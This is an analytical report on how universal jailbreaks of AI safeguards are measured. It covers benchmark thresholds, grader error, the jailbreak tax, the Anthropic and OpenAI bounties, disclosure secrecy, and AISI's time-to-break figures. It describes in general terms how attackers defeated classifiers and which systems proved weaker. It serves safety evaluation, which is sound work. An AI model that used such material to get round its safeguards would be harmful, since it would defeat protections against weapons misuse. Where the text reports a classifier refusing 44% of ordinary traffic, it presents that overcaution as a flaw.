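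Under an all-or-nothing rule, a method that gets nine answers out of ten counts the same as one that gets none. The rule is also demanding if a method gets only one try at each question. If the chance of success is the same and independent for each question, a method needs a 93% chance on each to have even odds of getting all ten answers. A method with a 75% chance on each question would get all ten only 5.6% of the time.

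But with three independent tries at each question, the same method would get answers to all ten about 85% of the time. A rule that sets the number of questions but not the number of tries therefore leaves the difficulty of meeting the standard largely unspecified.

The choice of cut-off can change whether a jailbreak counts as universal. In Anthropic's public demo, two participants passed exactly seven of the eight levels. If each used one method throughout, both methods would have counted as universal under FAR.AI's 75% rule, though on a much smaller set of questions.

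Four more participants passed all eight levels, but Anthropic accepted only one of their methods as clearly universal. It called another borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer and rework the method substantially for some of the other questions. Anthropic had reason to treat that case differently, since someone who must already know part of an answer gains less from the model.

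The remaining two participants also got detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic judged that their jailbreaks did not meet its criteria for universality. An attacker with only those eight questions would get the same answers from one universal jailbreak or several narrow ones, but a universal jailbreak should also work immediately on a ninth question, and the narrow ones may not.

FAR.AI's percentage rule allows a jailbreak to fail on some requests, but it counts every failure equally, whether trivial or crucial. In each domain, Timm and colleagues use 36 technical requests, whose content is dangerous whatever purpose the asker states, and 36 broader requests that make a harmful aim clear. A jailbreak could answer all 36 broad requests and only half the technical ones and still reach 54 of the 72. The 18 failures might include steps essential to a project.

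The rules can also miss a dangerous method. FAR.AI spread its technical requests evenly over six subdomains of each domain. A method that fully unlocked only one subdomain would fall far short of 75%, yet an attacker with one particular weapon in mind might need little more. Both Anthropic's and FAR.AI's rules use how much of a subject a method covers to estimate how far it would take an attacker along one route to a weapon. That is reasonable when nobody knows which route an attacker will take, but it can overstate or understate how much a method would help.

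The choice of requests matters as much as the number. Timm and colleagues looked for requests that would rarely have an innocent purpose, but did not try to make them as harmful as possible. They reasoned that extreme requests may be easier for safeguards to detect, and that a test made up of them would miss many others that a malicious person might make. Outside specialists who reviewed the technical requests largely agreed about biology, radiological and nuclear material, and cyberattacks, but their ratings were more mixed for chemistry and explosives, where dangerous and legitimate knowledge overlap more.

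FAR.AI's count almost entirely misses several narrow methods used together. The team started with 1,500 combinations of known techniques. In each domain, it tested them on 8 requests, then 24 others, and finally the full 72, dropping any combination that succeeded on fewer than half the requests in either of the first two stages. This screening saves a great deal of money, but it removes narrow methods before they are tested on most of the requests. The results therefore cannot be used to calculate the union rate that Maple, Kumar and Tapwal recommend, which here would be the share of the 72 requests that at least one method unlocks.

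### How grading errors move the bar

In Anthropic's public demo, Claude graded each reply by comparing it with one from an internal model without safeguards and deciding whether the two shared enough detail. Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall, and 10% of submissions for one question. Anthropic later estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run. In most of these cases, the participants had run the grader again. Anthropic re-graded the submissions of the two people who had stopped at seven levels.

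The grader also gave participants a quick verdict on each answer, which a real attacker would not get. Anthropic points out that a real attacker could test the information only by following the instructions, which is far slower and harder. An attacker might therefore have a working universal jailbreak without knowing which answers to trust.

FAR.AI's grader is stricter. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini gives each reply three scores from 0 to 1:

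- how fully the reply complies with the harmful request;
- how closely it addresses what the attacker wanted;
- what share of a checklist of harmful details it contains.

A success requires scores of at least 0.75 on compliance and relevance and 0.5 on the checklist. The team built the checklists from answers by a jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

To see how often the grader erred, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies by hand. Where two people labelled the same reply, they agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters on the same scale as Fleiss's kappa, and the score was far higher than in the study by Ganguli and colleagues. FAR.AI gave its labellers a written definition of success and a practice round, which probably helped them agree.

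The grader and the labellers disagreed on 84 replies. Reviewers labelled these again without seeing either verdict, and overturned the human label in 18 cases. After these corrections, the grader had missed 58 of 246 true successes (23.6%) and counted 8 of 354 failures as successes (2.3%). These figures may slightly understate the grader's errors, because nobody rechecked the replies on which the grader and the first labeller agreed, and both could have been wrong.

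A grader that misses nearly a quarter of successes raises the bar for every method. If r is the share of requests on which a method truly works, the earlier formula for grader error gives:

expected score = 0.764 × r + 0.023 × (1 − r)

For this to reach 75%, r must be about 98%, or 71 of the 72 requests. Timm and colleagues do not make this calculation. It assumes that the grader errs at the same rates on every method's replies. Under the same assumption, the error rates for each domain give very different thresholds.

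| Domain | True successes missed (%) | Failures wrongly passed (%) | Average score of a perfect method (%) | True rate needed to average 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 11.4 | 0.0 | 88.6 | 85% |
| Chemical | 19.0 | 7.6 | 81.0 | 92% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 22.9 | 2.2 | 77.1 | 97% |
| Explosives | 26.9 | 1.2 | 73.1 | Out of reach |
| Biological | 33.3 | 0.0 | 66.7 | Out of reach |
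| All domains | 23.6 | 2.3 | 76.4 | 98% |

In biology, a method that worked every time would score 67% on average and would pass, by luck, about one time in 12. These estimates are rough because each domain had only 42 to 60 true successes to check. For biology, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 23% to 46%, and at the lower end such a method would average slightly above 75%.

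The assumption of equal error rates is probably wrong too. Ten of the methods built by an expert passed in biology against Grok 4.3, one of the older models in FAR.AI's tests. That many passes would be hard to explain if the grader missed a third of every method's successes. It presumably misses a smaller share for some methods than for others.

The sampling also affects the result. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which supplied 400 of the 600 labelled replies, the team deliberately drew about half from replies the grader had marked as successes. The grader was right about 188 of the 194 replies it marked as successes (97%), but 58 of the 206 it marked as failures were also successes (28%). If those two shares hold for a method that scores 75%, it actually works on about 80% of requests, well below the 98% from the other calculation. It is unclear from this sample which estimate is closer,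 but under both, a method has to work on more than 75% of requests to reach the 75% bar.

These errors make FAR.AI's counts for the weaker models conservative, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge. They also make its biology results harder to interpret. A random search found no universal biology jailbreak in any of the four flagship models, though two of them had universal jailbreaks in every other domain. One likely reason is stronger protection, since biological weapons are among the risks developers have worked hardest on. The grader's high miss rate in biology may also have contributed.

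The grader's miss rate is unknown for the Claude and GPT models. The labelled sample included 100 random replies each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but the final labels counted none of the 200 as a true success, so the sample can't be used to measure how often the grader misses one. Harmful replies from those two models must have been uncommon, but if one method among the 1,500 were universal, so small a sample would probably have contained none of its successes.

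### Whether the answers are correct

A reply can pass all these checks and still be wrong. FAR.AI's labellers specialised in red teaming and had no weapons expertise. For technical requests, they judged whether a reply was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess, but did not judge its accuracy.

Accuracy matters because a jailbreak might damage the answers it unlocks. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax, after a 2025 paper of that name by Nikolić and colleagues. In principle, testers can measure it with questions whose answers they already know, by comparing the model's accuracy with and without the jailbreak:

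tax = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) ÷ accuracy without it

Suppose a model normally gets 90% of such questions right, but only 72% under a jailbreak, so the tax is 20%. If a project needs ten correct answers, and errors are independent and go unnoticed, the chance of getting all ten right falls from 35% to under 4%. A tax of that size would protect against long projects much better than against single questions.

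Developers cannot count on that protection. Timm and colleagues cite the 2025 paper as evidence that jailbreaks can reduce a model's abilities. They also cite *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a 2026 paper by Zhu and colleagues, as evidence that this loss disappears as models become more capable. If that holds generally, the protection is weakest in the models whose help would be most useful. FAR.AI did not measure the accuracy of the answers it collected, but it plans to assess capability more fully in later editions.

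Existing graders would catch some of the loss in answer quality that a jailbreak can cause. In the public demo, Claude graded answers by looking for details that also appeared in an unguarded model's reply, so a badly degraded answer should have failed. FAR.AI's checklist is more lenient because a reply passes with half the listed details. Both methods compare one model's answer with another's, so they would accept a mistake that both models make. For its continuing bounty, Anthropic grades answers on accuracy as well as detail, but it does not publish the rubric.

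### Cisco's 88% and FAR.AI's zero

Two reports about weapons safeguards in July 2026 seemed to contradict each other. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported success rates of up to 88% from tests by the technology company Cisco. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for weapons or cyberattacks in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

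The range in Constantin's article, from 8% to 88% over 15 models, matches one that Cisco had published in May for attacks on all topics together, so the 88% is not a rate for biological weapons. The news coverage followed an investigation by the *Wall Street Journal*. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* reports that Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation and drew potentially dangerous answers about biology, but it gives no success rate for that test.

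That earlier work is *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which tested 15 closed models in two ways. In the single-turn test, each model received 2,006 separate prompts. The multi-turn test used 6,986 attacks, about 466 per model, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies during a conversation. It measured the share of attacks that reached the attacker's goal. The highest rate was 88.30%, for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode switched off.

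In the multi-turn test, success rates by topic for all 15 models combined ranged from 3.7% for bomb threats to 61.3% for murder, among topics with at least 50 attacks. Conley and Chang don't discuss a separate rate for biological weapons. Most topics had only about five attacks per model, so such a rate for a single model would mean little.

The two teams tested no model in common, but both tested flagship or near-flagship models from the same four companies. The companies fall into the same two groups.

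| Company | Cisco: multi-turn success rate | FAR.AI: universal jailbreak in a later model |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast: 88.3% (43.5% with reasoning on) | Grok 4.5: found |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 73.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: found |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 24.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol: none found |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6: 16.2% | Claude Fable 5: none found |

Most of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from comparing one company's worst result with other companies' best. That doesn't explain why Cisco's attack success rates range from 11% to 25% across all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either company.

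The definition of success alone could explain that gap. Cisco counted every attack that reached its goal, on any topic and by any method, so an attacker could succeed on a fifth of those attempts without having a single method that works on 54 of 72 weapons requests. Developers also guard some subjects far more closely than others, and hate speech and profanity were among the weakest areas in Cisco's single-turn test.

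The difference in attack methods pushes the results in the same direction. FAR.AI fixed each attack in advance, with at most a scripted follow-up, and deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Cisco's multi-turn attackers could adapt. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.2% of single prompts and 11.2% of multi-turn attacks succeeded. Against GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.7% and 24.7%. Adaptation may not account for the whole rise, however. Amazon's three Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks much better than single prompts, which suggests that the two sets of prompts differed in difficulty.

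FAR.AI also tested newer models, at medium or high levels of reasoning. The reasoning setting alone can change a result substantially, since turning reasoning on halved Cisco's multi-turn attack success rate on Grok 4.1 Fast. The safeguards may also have differed. Conley and Chang say they studied the behaviour of base models, without a finished product's system prompts and content filters, while FAR.AI measured whatever defences came with each provider's service. Both teams used company-hosted models, so it is unclear how much the safeguards differed in practice.

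The accuracy of the grading is also unknown, because Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's existing testing process without rechecking them and publish no error rates. If Cisco's grader marked 5% of failed attacks as successes, that could account for up to 5 points of a model's attack success rate. This would be a large part of the 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 but very little of the 88% for Grok.

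The published results cannot separate these causes. To separate them, a team would have to run adaptive conversations on FAR.AI's 72 biology requests against the same models and have biologists check the answers.

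## Paying outsiders to find one universal jailbreak

FAR.AI and MLCommons chose their attacks in advance, so their tests could not show what a person who keeps adjusting a method might achieve. Developers have tried to find out through bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for flaws they report. Software companies have long used them to find security holes. In a jailbreak bounty, the developer gives participants a list of forbidden questions and pays anyone whose method gets the model to answer them.

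A bounty also measures how well safeguards resist attack. When it ends, the company can report how many people attacked the system, for how long, and how far the best of them got. The meaning of that result depends on who could enter, which safeguards they attacked, what earned the prize and when the test stopped. Outsiders can judge the result only if the company publishes those details.

Anthropic announced the first of its bounties for universal jailbreaks in August 2024. Participants would attack safeguards that the company had not yet released. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* mentions an existing invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) may therefore have overstated slightly when it reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying outside researchers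 who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs.

### The invitation-only test of 2024

About 800 people applied. Anthropic invited 405 of them, selecting for available time, red-teaming experience and sound ethical judgement. Fewer than half of those invited, 183, became active participants, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

The participants had two months to attack a prototype of Anthropic's classifiers, which guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic told them how the system was built. They had to get answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as a typical answer from a model without safeguards, and a report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many answers passed. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed and try once more.

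Anthropic estimated the hours from usage logs and adjusted them with a survey of participants. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually says "over 3,000 hours", which reflects the lower end. It warns that people may have overstated their hours in the survey.

Participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model gives. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. When Anthropic required the same detail as an unguarded model, no report answered more than five. The most successful participant answered six questions by combining several reports, as a real attacker could. Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest, so a different choice of ten questions could have changed the best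 score.

One report did at first seem to answer every question. Anthropic traced it to a fault in how it had connected the classifiers to the model and did not count it as a classifier failure. That is reasonable for a study of classifiers, but an attacker would not care which part of the system failed. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) later said the company recognises jailbreaks caused by such faults as legitimate vulnerabilities.

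The prototype would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it far too strict to release. It withstood this group of people, but the test did not show that a usable system could.

The scoring could have overstated or understated what attackers can achieve. Anthropic believes that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest, because participants found it easier to satisfy the grader than to defeat the classifiers. But participants earned the money as soon as an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded one, so they had little reason to improve it. Anthropic acknowledges that participants might have found stronger attacks with a better incentive.

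The company paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 for completing the survey. That is about $20 per estimated hour, or between $13 and $29 across the range of the estimate.

### The public demo of February 2025

Anthropic opened its next test to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants tried to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by newer classifiers, which refused far fewer harmless requests than the earlier ones. The demo had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons.

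Anthropic counted 13,960 people who tried the challenge, holding more than 800,000 chats over more than 10,000 hours. Its main figures cover only the 339 participants who passed at least one level, who held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours. Four participants passed all eight levels, which is 1.2% of the smaller group and 0.03% of the larger one. The smaller group better shows what practised attackers can do, but Anthropic selected it afterwards, based on the participants' success.

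The demo began without prizes. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. HackerOne, which runs Anthropic's bounties, describes them as four teams in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a method that Anthropic called borderline, and two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic added prizes for the two who had won neither original prize, and paid $55,000 in all.

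If the demo had closed after five days, Anthropic could have reported a second test with no universal jailbreak. A short test may not give people enough time to find one. The Anthropic safeguards report estimates that each of the four successful participants spent at least 33 hours on the task, and that the average was 50. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. After participants had solved seven questions, the last one took at least three more hours.

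The same report compares the quality of passing answers with that of an unguarded model's answers. The jailbreak answers' average scores, summed over the eight questions, come to about 69% of the unguarded model's total. On one question, the jailbreak answers scored slightly higher on average than the unguarded model's. Participants usually moved on once an answer passed, so the gap reflects where they stopped and may be a poor measure of what they could have extracted.

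It is hard to say why this test produced a universal jailbreak when the 2024 test had not. The estimated hours were similar, but almost everything else had changed, including the strictness of the classifiers, the questions, the number of attempts at the grader and the participants. Anthropic also points out that it left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and trained new classifiers.

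### From single tests to a standing bounty

In the next programme, again by invitation, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a deadline of 18 May. The company was preparing its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which are for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training to make CBRN weapons. On 22 May it moved the participants to another invitation-only bounty on its new model, Claude Opus 4. The announcement doesn't give the results or say how many people took part.

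The safeguards report, also from May 2025, says that the bounty and other red teaming had found several working methods, but it doesn't say how many. Most of them gave badly degraded answers, and Anthropic had a remedy for each, according to the report. In January 2026, Anthropic published figures for an earlier system that guarded the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Four jailbreaks had answered all eight test questions, and people reported taking 27 hours on average to find them. The 2026 paper does not name the programme, but the model and the prize range match the May bounty. If they are the same, the public learned of the bounty's four universal jailbreaks only after about eight months.

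*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of that paper, mentions a single universal jailbreak from a bounty on the earlier generation, probably the one from the public demo, but not the other four.

Anthropic now runs the bounty continuously. Under the March 2026 rules, it offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers about biological threats. Accepted participants get free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model, with the same classifiers that its customers face. This removes one weakness of the earlier tests, in which people attacked prototypes that might differ from the released product. But because the programme has no end date, outsiders can use its findings as evidence only if Anthropic reports them periodically. The rules give no figures for participants, submissions or payments.

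When payments ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, Anthropic calculated in its safeguards report that a skilled person who took 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak would earn $520 an hour, based on the top payment. But someone deciding whether to start must allow for failure, and with a one-in-ten chance of success, the expected pay is $52 an hour.

### The classifiers of January 2026

The January 2026 paper compares how four generations of safeguards hold up against human attackers, using eight CBRN questions for each. The first generation has separate classifiers for requests and replies. The second replaces them with one classifier that reads the whole exchange. In the third, a small classifier checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The fourth is the production version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its first check is a probe, which tests the model's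 internal activity using very little compute, and about 5.5% of traffic goes on to a larger classifier.

A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused (%) | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
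|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073 | 100 |
| One classifier for the exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the production version, with a top prize of $35,000. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Because the amount of testing varied so much between systems, Anthropic reports vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, which fell from 0.019 for the first system to 0.005 for the last.

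In a month-long trial on real traffic, the production version would have refused about one request in 2,000 (0.05%), compared with 44% for the 2024 prototype. The company puts the extra computation at roughly 1%.

The improvement in security is less certain because it is based on so few discoveries. If the production version were as vulnerable as the two-stage system, participants would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time, assuming discoveries are independent. Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, paid more for universal attacks and less for partial ones, and gave participants the old questions with their marking schemes as practice material. These changes should have helped the attackers, which if anything makes the later results more impressive, but they also make the rates harder to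 compare.

The attacks that worked often made the model's answers worse. Anthropic tried two of them on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. By the earlier formula, the jailbreak tax was 56% and 34%. Anthropic finds this variation worrying because it suggests that attackers could develop methods that reduce accuracy less.

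Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system without finding a universal jailbreak. According to a footnote in the paper, expert red teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a similar series since July 2025, with shorter lists of terms and no published results. The first, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. It asked for one prompt that would get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions, starting from a fresh chat. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also set ten questions and required that the prompt not trigger OpenAI's moderation. In April 2026, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five and limited the test to the desktop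 version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

| Target | Testing began | Questions | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 5 | $25,000, then $50,000 |
| GPT-5.6, permanent programme | July 2026 | Not stated | $50,000 |

All four bounties admit only people OpenAI has invited and applicants it has accepted. The two bounties of 2025 also offered $10,000 to the first team that got answers to all ten questions using several prompts. This second prize was useful for measurement because it could also reveal a set of narrow jailbreaks that together cover every question. The GPT-5.5 terms mention only smaller, discretionary awards for partial success.

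OpenAI's main prize is also harder to win than Anthropic's in one respect, because it requires a single prompt, while Anthropic accepts a general method that a person adapts to each question. An attacker who had to adapt a method slightly for each question could get all the answers without qualifying for OpenAI's main prize.

Testing on GPT-5.5 ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would make the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It had originally offered $25,000 only for the first universal jailbreak, so the increase may mean that nobody had yet found one. OpenAI may equally have wanted to attract more people or to outbid Anthropic's $35,000.

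OpenAI did not state in its announcements how many people took part in any of these programmes, how long they worked or whether anyone won. The bounties may have helped OpenAI repair its safeguards, but without those facts outsiders can't use them to judge how strong the safeguards are.

### What an unclaimed prize shows

Someone may still be able to break a company's safeguards even if nobody wins its prize. An unclaimed prize shows only that the people the company admitted did not deliver a qualifying jailbreak for the money offered before the deadline.

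For someone to claim a prize, a capable person has to enter and put in the time, succeed, and then report the method to the company. The chance of a claim is therefore a product:

chance of a claim = chance that a capable person tries × chance that they succeed × chance that they report it

Only the middle term describes the safeguards. Suppose a capable person would break weak safeguards 80% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time. If such a person always enters and always reports, the prize goes unclaimed 20% of the time when the safeguards are weak and 90% of the time when they are strong. An observer who first thought the two equally likely, and then saw the prize go unclaimed, should put the chance of strong safeguards at 82%.

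Now suppose there is only a 50% chance that a capable person enters, and a 75% chance that they would report a success. The prize then goes unclaimed 70% of the time if the safeguards are weak and 96% of the time if they are strong. The same unclaimed prize should raise the observer's confidence that the safeguards are strong only from 50% to 58%. These probabilities are invented, but they show how much weaker the evidence becomes when capable people may have stayed away or kept quiet.

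There is good reason to doubt that bounties always attract the people who could break the safeguards. The clearest case is Anthropic's two-stage system, which outside experts broke after bounty participants had failed to. The experts had automated tools, and the paper does not report how their time or pay compared with the participants', so skill alone may not explain the difference. A second case is known only secondhand. *Claude 4 You*, a commentary on the release of Claude Opus 4, reports that FAR.AI found a simple universal jailbreak in that model in a six-hour test, though Anthropic had just run a bounty on earlier versions of the safeguards.

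The terms can also keep people away. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected to the GPT-5.5 bounty because participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. One wrote that the subject was well within their interests but that the agreement was "a lot to ask". These comments show that some people who might have entered had reasons not to, though not how many capable people stayed out.

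Money affects both whether people enter a bounty program and whether they report what they find. A professional who charges $200 an hour gives up $10,000 by spending 50 hours on a bounty. The expected winnings from a $25,000 prize cover that loss only if the chance of winning is at least 40%. If only the first winner is paid, each additional skilled competitor lowers that chance. Some people may still enter out of curiosity or for the reputation.

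Someone who finds a universal jailbreak may also be able to sell it for more than the bounty pays. Anthropic acknowledges in its safeguards report that this "may undermine the efficacy of the bug bounty program". It therefore hires firms to watch for black markets in jailbreaks, tracks the number of active participants in the program and says it might raise the reward. Someone who wants to use a jailbreak to build a weapon would not report it for any reward Anthropic is likely to offer.

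Anthropic argues that an attacker could use a private jailbreak for long only by finding it well before bounty participants and other red teamers did, or by buying it from someone who had hidden it from the company. It considers both unlikely. The argument is reasonable if the bounty attracts people at least as able as the attackers, but it weakens with every skilled person who doesn't take part.

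A claimed prize is much stronger evidence than an unclaimed one because it shows that a method exists, regardless of why other people did not enter. The main remaining doubt is whether the company graded it properly. Either result applies only to the version tested. In May 2025, Anthropic cited the 2024 test and the public demo in support of its newly released safeguards, but cautioned that the released classifiers were smaller and tuned to refuse fewer harmless requests, so they might be less robust.

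### The dispute over secrecy

Anthropic and OpenAI both require participants in their current programmes to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's participants may say that the programme exists and that they take part. They need the company's permission to reveal the questions, details of the safeguards, the names of other participants or any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, replies, findings and communications.

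Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the MATS programme, and Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, argue that these terms protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public. The agreements have no time limit and make no exception for telling a government. They also leave it unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies. The companies grade submissions themselves, using unpublished rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this tempts the companies to understate what people find, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing.

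The developers have said little in reply. Anthropic says in its rules only that the agreement protects the programme's confidentiality, and OpenAI gives no reason in its announcements. Anthropic gives more detail about why it redacted its safeguards report, which it says contained company secrets, unfinished analysis and information that could help attackers. The last reason also applies to jailbreaks, because anyone could use a published method until the company fixed it. The critics agree that people should not post a powerful jailbreak openly before it is fixed.

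The main disagreement is over whether a jailbreak can safely be disclosed once it has been fixed. A developer could argue that disclosure is still dangerous, since the jailbreak may work on another company's model or give attackers a starting point for a new method. Anthropic's 2026 paper supports the second reason, because the company expects attackers to improve on the methods it had seen. But the paper also describes, in general terms, two classes of attack that had worked against the older classifiers. Anthropic evidently thinks some disclosure is safe once it has improved its defences, but under the bounty's rules only the company can decide when.

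Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise. Participants would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers immediately. Companies would publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. Eventually, an outside body would receive reports, grade them and coordinate repairs, as the CERT Coordination Center has done for software flaws since 1988.

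Both authors are well informed but have a stake in the matter. FAR.AI tests models for developers before release, and Barton-Cooper says he got only an automated reply when he reported a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI) in October 2025. They also credit OpenAI and Anthropic with being the only leading developers that have a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their security bug bounties. Anthropic has since opened an unpaid channel for reporting cyberattack jailbreaks that requires no non-disclosure agreement, so it does not regard such agreements as essential in every field.

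The critics also want regular figures for each model on how many jailbreaks people report, how severe they are and how long repairs take. These figures could show an attacker which model is weakest, even though they would not reveal a method. The same concern led MLCommons to pool its results for weapons. A company could reduce that risk by waiting to publish them until it had repaired the flaws or retired the model. Anthropic's 2026 paper comes close to this: it reports counts of attempts and discoveries for three superseded systems and the current one.

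## Measuring the time and money a universal jailbreak takes

Anthropic's counts of attempts and discoveries compare its own systems with one another. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Knowing whether testers broke a system therefore no longer helps to compare different companies' systems. The time needed still differed, as one system took an expert ten minutes to break and another took more than seven hours.

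Measuring effort can therefore distinguish between systems that a yes-or-no test would score the same. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Aware Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Language Models*, point out that computer security specialists already rate a system by its work factor, the computation an attacker needs to breach it. A safeguard that attackers can eventually break may still protect people if breaking it takes more resources than most attackers have.

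### Time to the first universal jailbreak

The simplest measure of effort is the time to the first universal jailbreak, counted from when testers begin their attack to when one method meets the test's standard for universality. The natural unit is person-hours, so two people who work for three hours each count as six person-hours.

If testers stop after 40 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, they know only that finding one would have taken them more than 40 hours. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Survival times are censored in the same way when a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive.

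Censored observations are easy to mishandle. Suppose three equally skilled testers attack the same system. One succeeds after 5 hours, another succeeds after 12, and the third gives up after 40. The average over the two successes is 8.5 hours, but this ignores the longest search. Treating the third tester as if they had succeeded at 40 hours gives 19 hours, which is still too low. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the standard estimate is:

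hours per jailbreak = total hours worked, including failed searches ÷ jailbreaks found

Here that is 57 ÷ 2, or 28.5 hours.

With real data, too, the average depends heavily on whether it includes the time of people who didn't fully succeed. In Anthropic's public demo, the four people who passed all eight levels averaged 50 hours each, but the combined time of everyone who passed at least one level comes to 925 hours for each of those four. Participants differed in ability, so the time a capable person needs is much less than the time a mixed group uses per success. Anthropic's 27-hour average for four jailbreaks of an earlier system also covers only successes.

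When nobody succeeds, the formula would divide by zero, so testers can only give a lower bound on the time needed. For example, red teamers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's production classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak.

### What AISI's testers recorded

AISI works with the leading developers to run stress tests, in which experts try to defeat a model's safeguards. It looks for jailbreaks that reliably get the model to answer forbidden questions about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. The table combines AISI's published times with figures from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, a member of AISI's staff.

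| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| One system, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Recent systems from different companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

The first row is the best-known result. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes it as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. But AISI does not name the two systems or indicate that they came from the same company, so some of the ratio may reflect a difference between developers.

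The two times also measure different kinds of work. In the first test, the expert found and applied an attack that was already public, while the second test required a new one. The ten minutes don't include the time spent inventing the public attack. This hardly matters to an attacker, because anyone can use a public method, but the ratio does not show that inventing a jailbreak became 40 times harder.

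Each time also comes from a single search, and luck affects how long a search takes. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, a single seven-hour search gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 280 hours for the true average. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. The direction of the change is believable, because developers had added new layers of protection in the meantime, but the figure of 40 is not precise.

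The second row may matter more to anyone reading a developer's claims, because the difference between subjects within one system is nearly as large as the headline difference between systems. A company can make biological misuse much harder while leaving other kinds of misuse almost as easy as before, and a tester who measured only those other kinds would see little progress.

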